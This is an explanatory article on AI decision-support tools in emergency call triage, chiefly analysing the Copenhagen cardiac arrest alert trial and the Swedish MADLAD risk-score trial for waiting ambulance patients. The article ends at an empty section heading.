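# How AI call-triage tools change emergency dispatch: operator judgement, supervision, training and escalation

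## How emergency calls are triaged and where AI enters

Emergency call triage means deciding by telephone how urgent a call for help is and what response it should get. Callers usually dial one short number, such as 112 in Denmark or 911 in the United States, and whoever answers has a few minutes to find out where the caller is and what has happened, and to decide whom to send. An operator is anyone in the call centre who answers emergency calls or sends help. In some centres a call-taker talks to the caller and a dispatcher sends the vehicle, while in others one person does both.

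Emergency call centres are adopting AI gradually. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), a short guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, presents it as decision support, meaning software that advises an operator who still makes the decision. Its examples include live transcription, keyword alerts and noise reduction. Call centres already used plenty of other software, and *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reserves "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and calls systems that run a fixed procedure "automation". By this definition, the electronic question sets that many operators follow are automation, though the line is not always sharp and people have often called older rule-based tools AI as well.

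### From pick-up to dispatch

In Copenhagen, 112 calls go first to a primary call centre for police, fire and medical emergencies, which passes every medical call to a separate medical dispatch centre. *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* (Møller, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how a nurse or paramedic there questions the caller using the Danish Index, a guideline-based tool that sorts the main complaint into one of 38 categories and the urgency into one of five levels. Level A means that a life may be at risk, and level B that the problem is urgent but not life-threatening. C and D patients can wait for an ambulance or for transport lying down, and E callers need only advice. The software then proposes a response and some guidance for the caller. A colleague in a logistical rather than medical role sends the vehicle. On a level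 A call, the nurse or paramedic keeps giving instructions, including for chest compressions if needed, until the ambulance arrives.

Perth, in Western Australia, relies much more on a script. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, report that its 85 call-takers need no clinical qualification. They take a first-aid course, learn medical terminology and qualify in the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a protocol that gives them the questions word for word. The opening phase, called case entry, covers the address, the phone number, and whether the patient is awake and breathing. Those answers can be enough to code the call as an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, in which the heart has stopped pumping and survival depends on resuscitation within minutes. The code is 09E01 if an unconscious patient is not breathing and 09E02 if it is uncertain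 whether they are breathing.

*Difficult calls to emergency medical dispatch centres* (Holmström, Blomberg and colleagues, 2025) examines three Swedish centres where only registered nurses answer calls. Their software starts with questions that rule out immediate threats to life, but it has no script, so nurses can adapt the conversation to the caller. Much of the rest of Sweden employs operators with mixed backgrounds, and in some regions nurses back them up with a second triage. Across 27,805 calls that 14 of the nurses in the study handled in 2022 and 2023, the median call lasted 5.1 minutes. About a quarter ended with an ambulance under lights and sirens, and 32% with a referral to care that did not involve an ambulance. Diversion, meaning sending a caller to a service other than an emergency response, was therefore routine for these nurses without any AI prompting it.

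Even finding out the address can take up most of a call. One of the Swedish callers had taken 45 painkillers and was walking along a railway line. The nurse decided fairly early that the caller had to get to hospital, but the call lasted eight and a half minutes because neither of them knew where the caller was.

Most of the 11 operators whom Møller and colleagues interviewed used the Danish Index to structure their questions but trusted their own clinical experience more. One complained that the Index does not distinguish between chest pain at 21 and at 55, so a young man who has probably strained a muscle in the gym gets an ambulance.

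Other staff are supposed to check this work. Supervisors run the floor and step in when a call goes badly, and Copenhagen keeps an emergency physician in the centre around the clock for operators to consult. In quality review, reviewers check handled calls against the centre's protocol to assess and coach operators. This depends on recordings, and the Swedish centres record every call partly for this purpose. The three centres take about 114,000 calls a year, which at five minutes each comes to some 9,500 hours of audio, so a human reviewer can hear only a sample. As a result, operators can get little feedback. One Copenhagen operator joked that they inferred their work was decent because they hadn't been fired yet. The operators there wanted more feedback, with recordings, from someone who knew the job.

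### What operators listen for

The operator cannot see the patient and must rely on words and sounds, which can be misleading in cardiac arrest. Many patients still gasp for some minutes after the heart stops, which clinicians call agonal breathing, and callers mistake it for real breathing. A systematic review, *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, found that difficulty recognising abnormal breathing dominated the research. Australian call-takers interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* described callers who say that the patient is breathing, then add that he is snoring or sounds like a fish. The call-takers disregard the first remark when they hear the second. Many of them treat any doubtful answer as "not breathing effectively" and start resuscitation, ready to stop if necessary.

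Perera and colleagues listened to 375 calls from the first half of 2021 that Perth's call-takers had dispatched as cardiac arrests, and sorted what callers said about the patient into 23 categories. Ambulance crews confirmed an arrest in 320 of the calls. In 32 calls the caller said at some point that the patient was breathing, and 22 of those patients (69%) were in arrest. The share must be far lower among all callers who say that someone is breathing, since the study included only calls that a call-taker had already judged to be arrests, often because the callers had contradicted themselves (15 of the 32 also said "not breathing").

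Tone of voice can also affect triage, sometimes without good reason. In the experiment behind *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance*, physicians and lay operators took simulated calls from virtual patients. The patients' replies were recorded by actors, and a computer altered how physically dominant the voices sounded, which influenced the triage decisions. Holmström and colleagues had the impression while listening to calls that nurses took male callers more seriously. When they checked all 27,805 calls, they found that male patients had about 8% higher odds of a top-priority ambulance. The association is weak, and medical need may explain some of it, but a model trained on past priorities would still learn this pattern.

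Emergency calls also carry background sounds, such as traffic, an alarm, shouting or another person's laboured breathing. Noise reduction may make the caller easier to understand but also remove a sound that an experienced operator would have noticed.

All of this works best when the caller is the patient or is beside the patient, but usually someone other than the patient calls. *Health care pathways described by care-seekers following a call*, a Swedish study of 156 incidents, found that patients made 8% of the calls, people close to them 66% and bystanders 14%. Some callers are not in the same town as the patient. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* quotes a son reporting what his mother had told him by phone about her husband's collapse. When the son mentioned seizures, the operator had to ask whether he meant his mother or her husband.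 When callers were not at the scene, the operators dropped the question protocol and sent help based on the description alone. Yokohama excluded such calls from its triage scheme. *Evaluation of an algorithm for estimating a patient's life threat risk* reports that the city judged 6,186 of 67,213 calls unfit for triage because the caller was only relaying information.

Second-hand accounts mislead because the operator cannot test them. In one Swedish call, the caller said that a sick neighbour was taking a breath about every 20 minutes and had not urinated for three days. No living patient could be breathing that rarely, though the second claim might have been true. The caller had trouble with the language and did not know the neighbour well, so could not confirm either claim. After seven minutes, the nurse sent an ambulance without lights and sirens. An AI model using a transcript of that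 call would receive the same false statement about the patient's breathing.

### Five kinds of tool

The AI tools now in use or on trial enter the triage process at different points, and they differ most in who must act on their output.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alert | The sound or running transcript of a call | A message, during the call, that a model suspects a condition or recommends an action | The operator on the call |
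| Ranking of waiting patients | What operators have recorded about each patient still without an ambulance | A risk score for each, or an ordered list | The dispatcher with the next free ambulance |
| Diversion prompt | The call so far, as speech or recorded answers | A suggestion to offer a nurse line or another service | The operator, and then the caller, who may refuse |
| Review of recorded calls | Finished recordings and the centre's protocol | Scores, or a list of steps the operator missed | The quality reviewer or supervisor |
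| Voice agent | The caller's speech | Spoken questions and answers, then a report, a referral or a transfer | The software, until a human takes over |

A live alert has the least time to be useful because it has to appear during case entry or soon after, while the operator is also listening and typing. The best-studied example is an alert in Copenhagen for cardiac arrest, where minutes decide the outcome. Alerts are also being combined with the script. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* reports that APCO, an association of public-safety communications staff, agreed in 2026 to have its protocols built into CommsCoach ASSIST, an AI product from GovWorx.

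Ranking patients comes after triage and matters only when ambulances are short. Several patients then have the same priority code, and someone must decide who gets an ambulance first. Without a model, the dispatcher decides using the codes, the waiting times and anything learned by calling back. One Copenhagen operator described phoning callers again to ask whether the patient had got worse.

A mistaken diversion prompt may keep an ambulance from someone who needs it, whereas a false cardiac arrest alert sends one unnecessarily. Seattle is worth following because its fire department used AI on medical calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

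Review software is not used during live calls, so its mistakes affect the operator first, and affect patients only through what the operator learns from them. Its appeal is clear from those 9,500 hours.

While a voice agent has the caller to itself, it makes decisions rather than supporting an operator's. A fact sheet from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, blurs this distinction by calling AI a decision-support tool and also crediting it with automating initial detection and triage. Software that does the initial triage has made a decision before any operator hears the caller. The examples so far are narrow. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes the use of AI in New Orleans for duplicate reports of car crashes when no human is free, and *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency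 Calls* (2026) covers the police non-emergency line in Boulder.

### How to count the errors

A hypothetical centre takes 1,000 calls, 20 of them for cardiac arrest. A model raises an alert on 64 of these calls, and 16 of those are arrests.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 932 of 980, or 95%.
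- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases: 16 of 64, or 25%.

Three alerts in four are false, despite the good sensitivity and specificity, because arrests are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 calls were arrests, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 80 true alerts and 44 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to about 65%. The same model can therefore seem reliable or a nuisance, depending on how common arrests are among the calls it handles.

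Undertriage means giving a call too low a priority, and overtriage means giving it too high a priority. If the operator also misses the four arrests without an alert and codes them as something milder, they are undertriaged. If the operator treats every alert as an arrest, up to 48 calls are overtriaged.

Human triage makes errors on a large scale, both missing seriously ill callers and sending emergency responses to people who don't need them. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* followed 12,653 adults who rang Yorkshire's ambulance service with suspected COVID-19 in spring 2020. Within 30 days, 1,405 of them had died or needed organ support. Of those, 70 had received no emergency response, which gives a sensitivity of 95%. Specificity was about 17%, because most of the callers who neither died nor needed organ support also received a response.

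Following a guideline strictly can push the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity further. In *Effect and accuracy of emergency dispatch telephone guidance to bystanders in trauma*, operators identified only 35% of the first-aid measures that patients' injuries called for. If they had applied their guideline as a strict algorithm, sensitivity would have been 94% and specificity 8%, meaning they would have recommended nearly every measure whether or not the patient needed it.

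All these figures depend on how researchers define a true case, and their definitions differ. The Yorkshire study used death or organ support. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* compared Swedish operators working with and without a nurse's support, and used the ambulance crew's first assessment of the patient. Someone who needed a week of oxygen on a ward and then recovered would count as overtriaged by the Yorkshire measure and quite possibly as correctly triaged by the Swedish one. Error rates from two studies, or from a tool's maker and a centre, are comparable only if both define a true case in the same way.

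### How many centres use AI

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, the most recent figure for the country. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought that AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

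The 42% is best treated as an upper limit. It includes centres still deciding whether to use AI as well as those that run it on every shift, so the share with a tool in daily use could be much smaller. The figure comes from 740 professionals, several of whom may work at the same centre, and how well they represent the country depends on who received the questions and who answered.

An earlier survey separates use of AI from interest in it. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes the survey as a joint project of NENA, the American association of 911 professionals, and Carbyne, a company that sells call-handling platforms and so has a stake in the answers. Of its 1,379 respondents, 42% were not using AI but were interested in it, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. The December survey also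 reported 42%, but that figure means nearly the opposite. EMS1's account of the 2025 results puts automated call screening at 4% of centres. In 79% of centres, the same staff answered both emergency and non-emergency calls, so even a voice agent confined to the non-emergency line would change the work of the people who answer 911.

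## The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases for research published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18 studies of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch. Only two were randomised trials. One, from Sweden, tested risk scores for waiting patients. The other took place in Copenhagen on calls from 2018 and 2019, and was the first randomised test of a model that analyses live calls and alerts the operator. Operators recognised about as many cardiac arrests with the alerts as without them, and took just as long to do so.

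The researchers concluded that operators had not complied with the alerts. Their timing data support this fairly well, but their data on how many arrests operators recognised support it much less, because operators recognised nearly all the arrests in the trial without help.

### The model and the 2019 study

Copenhagen's emergency service started working with Corti, a new technology company, after a meeting in March 2016, according to Region Hovedstaden, the capital's regional authority. The region had about 1,300 out-of-hospital cardiac arrests a year. Callers recognised about 30% of them without help, and staff on the 112 emergency line recognised about 73% of the rest. That left around 230 a year that nobody recognised during the call.

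*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how Corti's software works in two steps. One neural network turns the sound of the call into text, and a classifier then uses the text to classify the call as a cardiac arrest or not. Corti trained the system on recordings labelled the same way. During a live call, it recalculates the probability of an arrest every second from everything the caller and operator have said so far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert can appear on the operator's main screen. The alert reads "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*.

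The alert came without an explanation, so operators could not see which words had triggered it. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* points out that the details are proprietary, so outside researchers know little more. Because the classifier works on text, a background gasp that nobody describes probably has little or no effect on the estimate.

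The case for a trial came from Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*. They ran the model on recordings of 108,607 Copenhagen calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests that met their criteria. The model detected 84.1% of the arrests, while the operators who had taken the calls recognised 72.4%. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the operators. But it also raised more false alarms. Of the calls it flagged, 20.9% were arrests, compared with 33.0% of those in which operators had suspected one.

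In the same study, the model detected 117 arrests that operators had missed, while operators recognised only 10 that the model missed. Alerts could therefore have helped operators recognise at most 117 more arrests in 2014, or 13% of the total. Both the model and the operators missed another 136, which would have gone unrecognised even if operators had followed every alert.

The model and the operators fail on many of the same calls because both depend on what the caller tells them. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examines the model's errors during the live period. In 31% of the arrests the model missed, the caller had described a completely different condition. In 28% the caller had reported normal breathing, and in 23% there was a language barrier.

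### Design

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues randomised calls rather than operators. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers excluded some of these, including calls where the alert came only after the operator had put the caller on hold to consult a physician. A computer program then randomly assigned the remaining 5,242 calls to two groups. In 2,581 calls, the operator saw the alert. In the other 2,661, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it.

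Operators were free to ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were told to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The 2019 study had suggested a less demanding response, in which the model's output would prompt operators to pay closer attention to breathing and consciousness. An operator in the trial who responded to an alert by asking one more question about breathing was arguably using it sensibly, but had not followed the instruction.

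After randomisation, the researchers kept only the arrests that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry confirmed. They also removed repeat calls, calls from the police, calls forwarded from other services, arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew, and calls where someone had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). That left 654 calls, 318 with the alert and 336 without. Reviewers who did not know which group a call belonged to listened to the recordings and noted when the operator recognised the arrest.

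Dropping seven-eighths of the randomised calls should not have favoured either group, since whether the registry confirmed an arrest had little to do with what appeared on the operator's screen. But every call left in the main analysis was a real arrest that the model had correctly flagged, so the comparison shows only the effect of true alerts. It does not show how false alerts affected the other calls, for example whether they distracted operators or led them to send ambulances needlessly.

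Lee and colleagues judged the trial to have "some concerns" for risk of bias, the middle grade on the scale they used. One weakness is that the researchers registered the trial in August 2019, eleven months after it began. Late registration can allow researchers to choose an outcome after seeing data, but recognition of cardiac arrest was the obvious choice here and the result did not favour the tool.

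### Results

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Operator started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below .05, and none of these P values is close to that threshold. The trial did not include survival as an outcome.

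Operators sometimes recognised an arrest but did not start CPR instructions, a problem the alert was not built to solve (see the third row of the table). In the group with alerts, this happened in 90 arrests, compared with 22 that operators failed to recognise. Some of those 90 callers will not have needed instructions (health professionals made 28% of the calls in the alert group), and a few could not get to the patient.

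Blomberg and colleagues also compared the model with the operators on all 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 confirmed arrests. The model had higher sensitivity than the operators (85.0% against 77.5%) but lower positive predictive value (17.8% against 55.8%). In the abstract, they write that the model recognised significantly more arrests than operators alone, and in the conclusion they make the stronger claim that AI surpassed human recognition.

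That comparison is too generous to the model. The percentages imply that it flagged about 5,300 calls, more than three times the 1,540 or so that operators judged to be arrests. Operators could also have found more arrests by treating more doubtful calls as arrests. A fair comparison would set the model's threshold so that it flagged as many calls as the operators did, then count the arrests each found, but the article does not report one.

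Together, the centre's staff saw about five alerts a day during the trial, of which about four were false. Some of the false alerts were understandable. A 2023 review by Blomberg and colleagues found that 28% of them concerned patients whom callers described as unconscious, and 13% concerned people who had clearly been dead too long for resuscitation, so operators lost nothing by ignoring those alerts. The researchers estimated that obeying every alert would have increased dispatches with lights and sirens by 2.7%.

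### Did operators fail to comply?

Operators recognised 93.1% of the 318 cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert, so ignoring alerts could have affected recognition in at most 22 of those calls. This counts against a common interpretation of the trial. The researchers wrote that "it appears that dispatchers did not comply with alerts", and many readers have concluded from this that the model was good but stubborn staff ignored it.

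The analysis covered only flagged calls, which excluded most of the cases where operators struggle. Operators recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but 90.5% of flagged arrests in the control group, where they saw no alert. If a caller describes an arrest clearly enough for the model to flag it, the operator usually recognises it too.

The baseline recognition rate of 90.5% left little room for improvement. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, a figure they took from the difference between the model and the operators in the 2019 study. A gain that large would have meant recognising 100.5% of the arrests. If operators had acted on every alert, the gain would have been 9.5 points.

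The target was less unreasonable when the researchers set it. In the 2014 recordings, operators had recognised 655 of the 772 arrests that the model caught, or 84.8%, which left 15 points to gain. A rise of 10 points would then have required operators to act on about two-thirds of the alerts for arrests they would otherwise have missed. By the time of the trial, operators were missing fewer arrests, so the trial needed to be much larger to detect the smaller improvement that was still possible. It included 654 calls, slightly fewer than the planned 712.

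The recognition rate was 2.6 percentage points higher in the alert group than in the control group. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +7 points. Operators missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert group, compared with about 30 expected at the control group's rate. The alerts may have helped operators recognise eight arrests they would otherwise have missed, but the interval includes both zero and more than 20. If alerts had truly halved the number of missed arrests, a trial of this size would still have had about a one-in-three chance of finding no significant difference. The result is therefore compatible both with operators ignoring every alert and with operators acting on most of the alerts that could have changed their decision.

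Timing is better evidence of non-compliance. In the alert group, the alert appeared after an average of 1.39 minutes, and operators recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later. In the control group, where operators could not see the alert, the gap was 22 seconds. Operators in the alert group would have saved about 20 seconds if they had acted as soon as the alert appeared. Calls varied widely, so an average saving of about 10 seconds is possible, but the published figures make a saving of 20 seconds unlikely.

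Even this does not show that operators disregarded the alerts. An operator who sees "Suspect cardiac arrest" still has to find out whether the patient is awake and breathing, and may already be asking. Checking the alert could easily take 20 seconds. Checking was reasonable because four in five alerts were false, but it would use up the time the alert was supposed to save. The software recorded the time of every alert, but the article does not report how many alerts the operators heeded, so readers cannot tell whether an operator checked an alert or ignored it.

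### Training, learning and downtime

Blomberg and colleagues regretted not giving operators more education about the model. Operators had received a protocol for responding to alerts, and more training might well have made them respond faster. It could have done little to improve recognition, since even perfect compliance could have added only 22 recognised arrests in the alert group.

Training without AI may achieve more than the alerts. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of how operators recognise arrests. In one, a Danish programme trained operators to use their existing protocol strictly on every call, and recognition rose from 82% to 93%. That study compared periods before and after the training, with no randomised control group, so other changes may explain part of the rise. The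 rise is still larger than the Copenhagen alerts could have produced in the calls analysed.

The comparison between the groups could also miss a benefit, because the same operators handled calls with and without visible alerts. If the alerts taught them to notice certain phrases, or the trial made them think of cardiac arrest more often, they would have improved on the control calls too. The researchers foresaw this, and the trial's registry entry includes the question of whether any increase in recognition would come from the alerts or from operators' greater focus on cardiac arrest.

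The rise from 84.8% in 2014 to 90.5% in the control group is weak evidence of such an effect. But four years had passed, and the trial excluded some kinds of call that the earlier study had kept, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Separate results for the early and late months of the trial would help to test for the effect, since learning should have made the control group improve over time. Randomising whole centres or groups of operators would have dealt with the problem more directly.

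The model processed only 74.7% of the 226,130 calls the centre received during the trial, because the servers were too small for the load. The researchers found that the downtime fell evenly across the day, across operators, and across calls with and without arrests, so it should not have biased the comparison, and they extended the trial to make up for the missed calls. The downtime also made the absence of an alert uninformative for operators, since it could mean that the model suspected nothing, that the trial had suppressed its alert, or that the server was down.

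### Later tests

When Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched in June 2024, the Copenhagen trial was still the only randomised trial of any method for improving operators' recognition of cardiac arrest, with or without AI. Lee and colleagues searched two years later and found no further trial of alerts for a suspected condition. Researchers have kept building models, but none of the 11 model-development studies in their review tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

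Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Swedish study that tested another cardiac arrest model on calls from 2018, including 851 confirmed arrests. Within the first minute, the model recognised 36% of the arrests and operators recognised 25%. By the end of the calls, the totals were similar, with the model finding 52 arrests that operators missed and missing 38 that operators found. Alerts from such a model would be useful mainly for helping operators recognise arrests sooner, but Copenhagen's operators were no faster when they received alerts.

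Alerts may have more room to help with stroke than with cardiac arrest. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a model developed in Copenhagen with Corti's participation. On calls from 2021, the model had a sensitivity of 63.0%, compared with 52.7% for the call handlers, according to NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*. Its positive predictive value was also higher, at 24.9% against 17.1%, so a smaller share of the strokes it flagged were false alarms. Call handlers missed almost half of the strokes, while operators in the cardiac arrest trial's control group missed 9.5% of flagged arrests.

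Whether dispatchers would act on a stroke alert is unknown, because the Danish stroke study used past calls. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, a Norwegian study by Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), combined a retrospective analysis with an exploratory evaluation of a decision-support model, but it was not a randomised trial of live alerts either.

Two further tests of cardiac arrest alerts should add to the evidence. A team led by Karen Smith has a randomised trial of an alert called AIDE in the Australian state of Victoria, where operators have historically missed more than 20% of arrests. The Heart Foundation, an Australian charity, describes the trial among its research projects. Safer Care Victoria, a state health agency, lists the ambulance service as the lead organisation for the AI work, with the emergency call-taking authority and Monash University as partners.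 The trial's results were not among those that Lee and colleagues found in August 2026.

The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* announces a $1.6 million grant for the other test, a Canadian trial of an alert in several 911 centres. Each centre will alternate between periods with the AI and periods without it, so operators won't switch between the two conditions from call to call, though they will carry anything they have learned from the AI into the next period without it. Unlike the Copenhagen alert, this one will show how likely an arrest is and explain why. The researchers will measure bystander CPR, survival, and whether operators trust and use the tool.

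Christian Vaillancourt, who leads the Canadian study, says early testing suggests an improvement in survival of about five per cent, which could save 2,000 lives a year across the country. Canada has one arrest every 12 minutes, or nearly 44,000 a year, so this would mean saving about one patient in 22. That looks optimistic given the Copenhagen figures. If operators there had obeyed every alert, they would have caught 54 missed arrests among the 654 analysed, or one in 12. More than half of those 54 patients would have had to survive to match the Canadian estimate through better recognition alone. Canadian operators may miss more arrests, and quicker CPR could also save patients whose arrests they already recognise, but for that the alerts would have to make operators faster, which they did not do in Copenhagen.

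## The Swedish trial of risk scores for waiting patients

In the other randomised trial, dispatchers followed the software's recommendation about four times in five. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested risk scores for patients waiting for an ambulance. The trial, known as MADLAD, recruited patients in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland between February 2021 and December 2024. The scores clearly changed which patients got the first ambulance, but it is much less certain that those patients were sicker, because that result only just reached statistical significance.

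### One free ambulance

The two regions had 499,000 inhabitants and 32 ambulances at the busiest times. In each centre, two or three nurses answered calls and one dispatcher sent the ambulances. The nurses' software set a priority from the answers to its questions. Priority 1 patients got an ambulance with lights and sirens, and priority 2 patients got one without. The centres usually kept an ambulance back for the next priority 1 call, so most patients who had to wait were priority 2. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019), which covers an earlier version of the model, adds that Uppsala could delay ambulances for the less urgent priority 2 patients, classed as 2B, to keep some available.

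The median patient in the trial waited 45 minutes for dispatch. According to slides from Sjukvårdens Larmcentral (2025), which runs the centres, patients are to be reassessed after 30 minutes for priority 2A and after an hour for 2B. Staff can also ask an on-call physician to help them prioritise. The slides list 3,174 cases that were 2A when they reached the physician. Of these, 2,958 stayed at 2A and 96 moved up to lights and sirens.

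These patients are hard to tell apart by telephone. Their median age in the trial was 77. According to the registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, they often have non-specific symptoms.

When an ambulance came free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen, usually two, and pressed a button to compare them. The dispatcher was supposed to leave out situations where something other than medical risk would decide who got the ambulance, for instance if one patient was much closer to it, was lying outdoors in the cold, or already had healthcare staff with them. The trial also excluded calls that had come in more than 30 minutes apart. The server then randomly showed or hid the model's recommendation.

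In both arms, the dispatcher then discussed the patients with the nurses who had triaged them before sending the ambulance. The trial therefore compared discussions with and without a score. It did not test whether a score could replace the discussion.

### The model and the screen

The model used gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Of its 2,367 inputs, 861 were particular answers to the software's questions, and 1,432 were words or two-word phrases from the nurses' free-text notes. The rest covered the patient's age and sex, the type of call, the location and the time. Unlike the Copenhagen model, it did not process the call itself, so it could not use anything the nurse heard but did not record.

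From these inputs, the model estimated the probability of four outcomes:

- The ambulance crew finds something abnormal in its first check of airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness (weight 4).
- The crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2).
- The crew gives treatment such as medication or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance (weight 1).
- The patient is admitted to hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days (weight 1).

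The risk score combines the four probabilities using those weights. Suppose patient A has probabilities of 20%, 5%, 50% and 40%, and patient B has 10%, 5%, 60% and 60%. A weighted sum gives A 1.8 and B 1.7, so A comes first, although B is more likely to need treatment and to be admitted to hospital.

The model's predictions were only modestly accurate. Spangler and colleagues report C-indexes between 0.583 and 0.746, depending on the outcome, where guessing would score 0.5. The C-index measures how often the model gave a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not.

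A mark on the dispatcher's screen showed which patient had the highest score. It was red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low, with the cutoff set so that about half the situations would fall into each group. The dispatcher could click on the mark for more detail. According to *EMDAI*, the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova's page on the project that developed the tool, studies of how staff in the centres worked led the team to rework the intervention before the trial.

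### Did the sickest patient come first?

The researchers judged each decision using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. The ambulance crew measured these on arrival without knowing which arm of the trial the patient was in. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS. Ties also counted as correct, so a random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time rather than 50% or less.

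| Outcome | Score shown (660 situations) | Score hidden (585 situations) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with the highest NEWS came first | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Patient with the worst combined outcome came first (first site only) | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Average NEWS gap between the patient sent for first and the others | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Patient with the highest risk score came first | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch, first patient | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |
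| Median total wait for dispatch, first patient | 29 minutes | 32 minutes |

Experienced nurses and dispatchers did only 6.8 percentage points better than chance without the scores, and 12.6 points better with them. Spangler and colleagues suggest that telephone triage may be this difficult, or that NEWS may not fully capture who needs an ambulance. For example, an old man with a broken hip can be in great pain while his vital signs are nearly normal, so a dispatcher who sent him an ambulance first would often have been counted as wrong.

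The odds of choosing the patient with the highest NEWS were 1.28 times as high with the risk scores as without them (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = .047). The interval corresponds to a gain of between zero and about 11 percentage points.

The result is even more fragile than that suggests. Crews had not recorded 11% to 14% of the values for each vital sign, and 4% to 5% were still missing after the researchers added hospital measurements. They filled the gaps with ten sets of plausible values, which a computer generated partly at random. Spangler and colleagues found that changing the random seed, the number that starts this process, could change whether the result was statistically significant. They sensibly ask readers not to treat the P value as a pass or a fail.

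The trial was also too small. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Even 1,500 looks too few. Their pilot data suggested that the scores would raise correct decisions from 65.3% to 70.3%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting such a rise requires about 1,400 situations in each arm. With 1,245 situations in total, the chance was slightly under half. Statistically significant results from small trials tend to be exaggerated, but the observed gain of 5.8 points is close to the 5 points expected from the pilot data, which is some reason to believe it.

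The other outcomes add little independent support. The difference in the second row of the table was significant (P = .041), but that row covers mostly the same decisions and uses the outcomes the model was trained to predict. The difference in the third row was not significant (P = .086).

Spangler and colleagues chose NEWS partly to avoid giving the model an unfair advantage over dispatchers who might have a different idea of risk. The model still had some advantage, because the researchers had set the 4:2:1:1 weights to make its risk score behave like NEWS, and no one had similarly aligned the dispatchers' judgements with NEWS.

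Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, a worse rating than they gave the Copenhagen trial, and urged caution about its modest gain. The analysis excluded about a third of the 1,845 randomised situations. In 250 of these, a patient declined to take part after receiving information about the study by post. The other 350 were excluded for protocol violations, mostly because the dispatcher had compared the same patients again before sending any of them an ambulance.

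The trial also contains less evidence from a second centre than its description suggests. That centre joined in June 2024 and supplied 139 of the 1,245 situations.

A better choice of first patient also does not show that anyone's health improved. All these patients were waiting for a low-priority ambulance, and sending one to a patient sooner meant that another patient waited longer. The median wait across all patients was 45 minutes in both arms. The safety monitoring committee identified no incidents, which is reassuring but is little evidence of benefit.

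### How dispatchers used the scores

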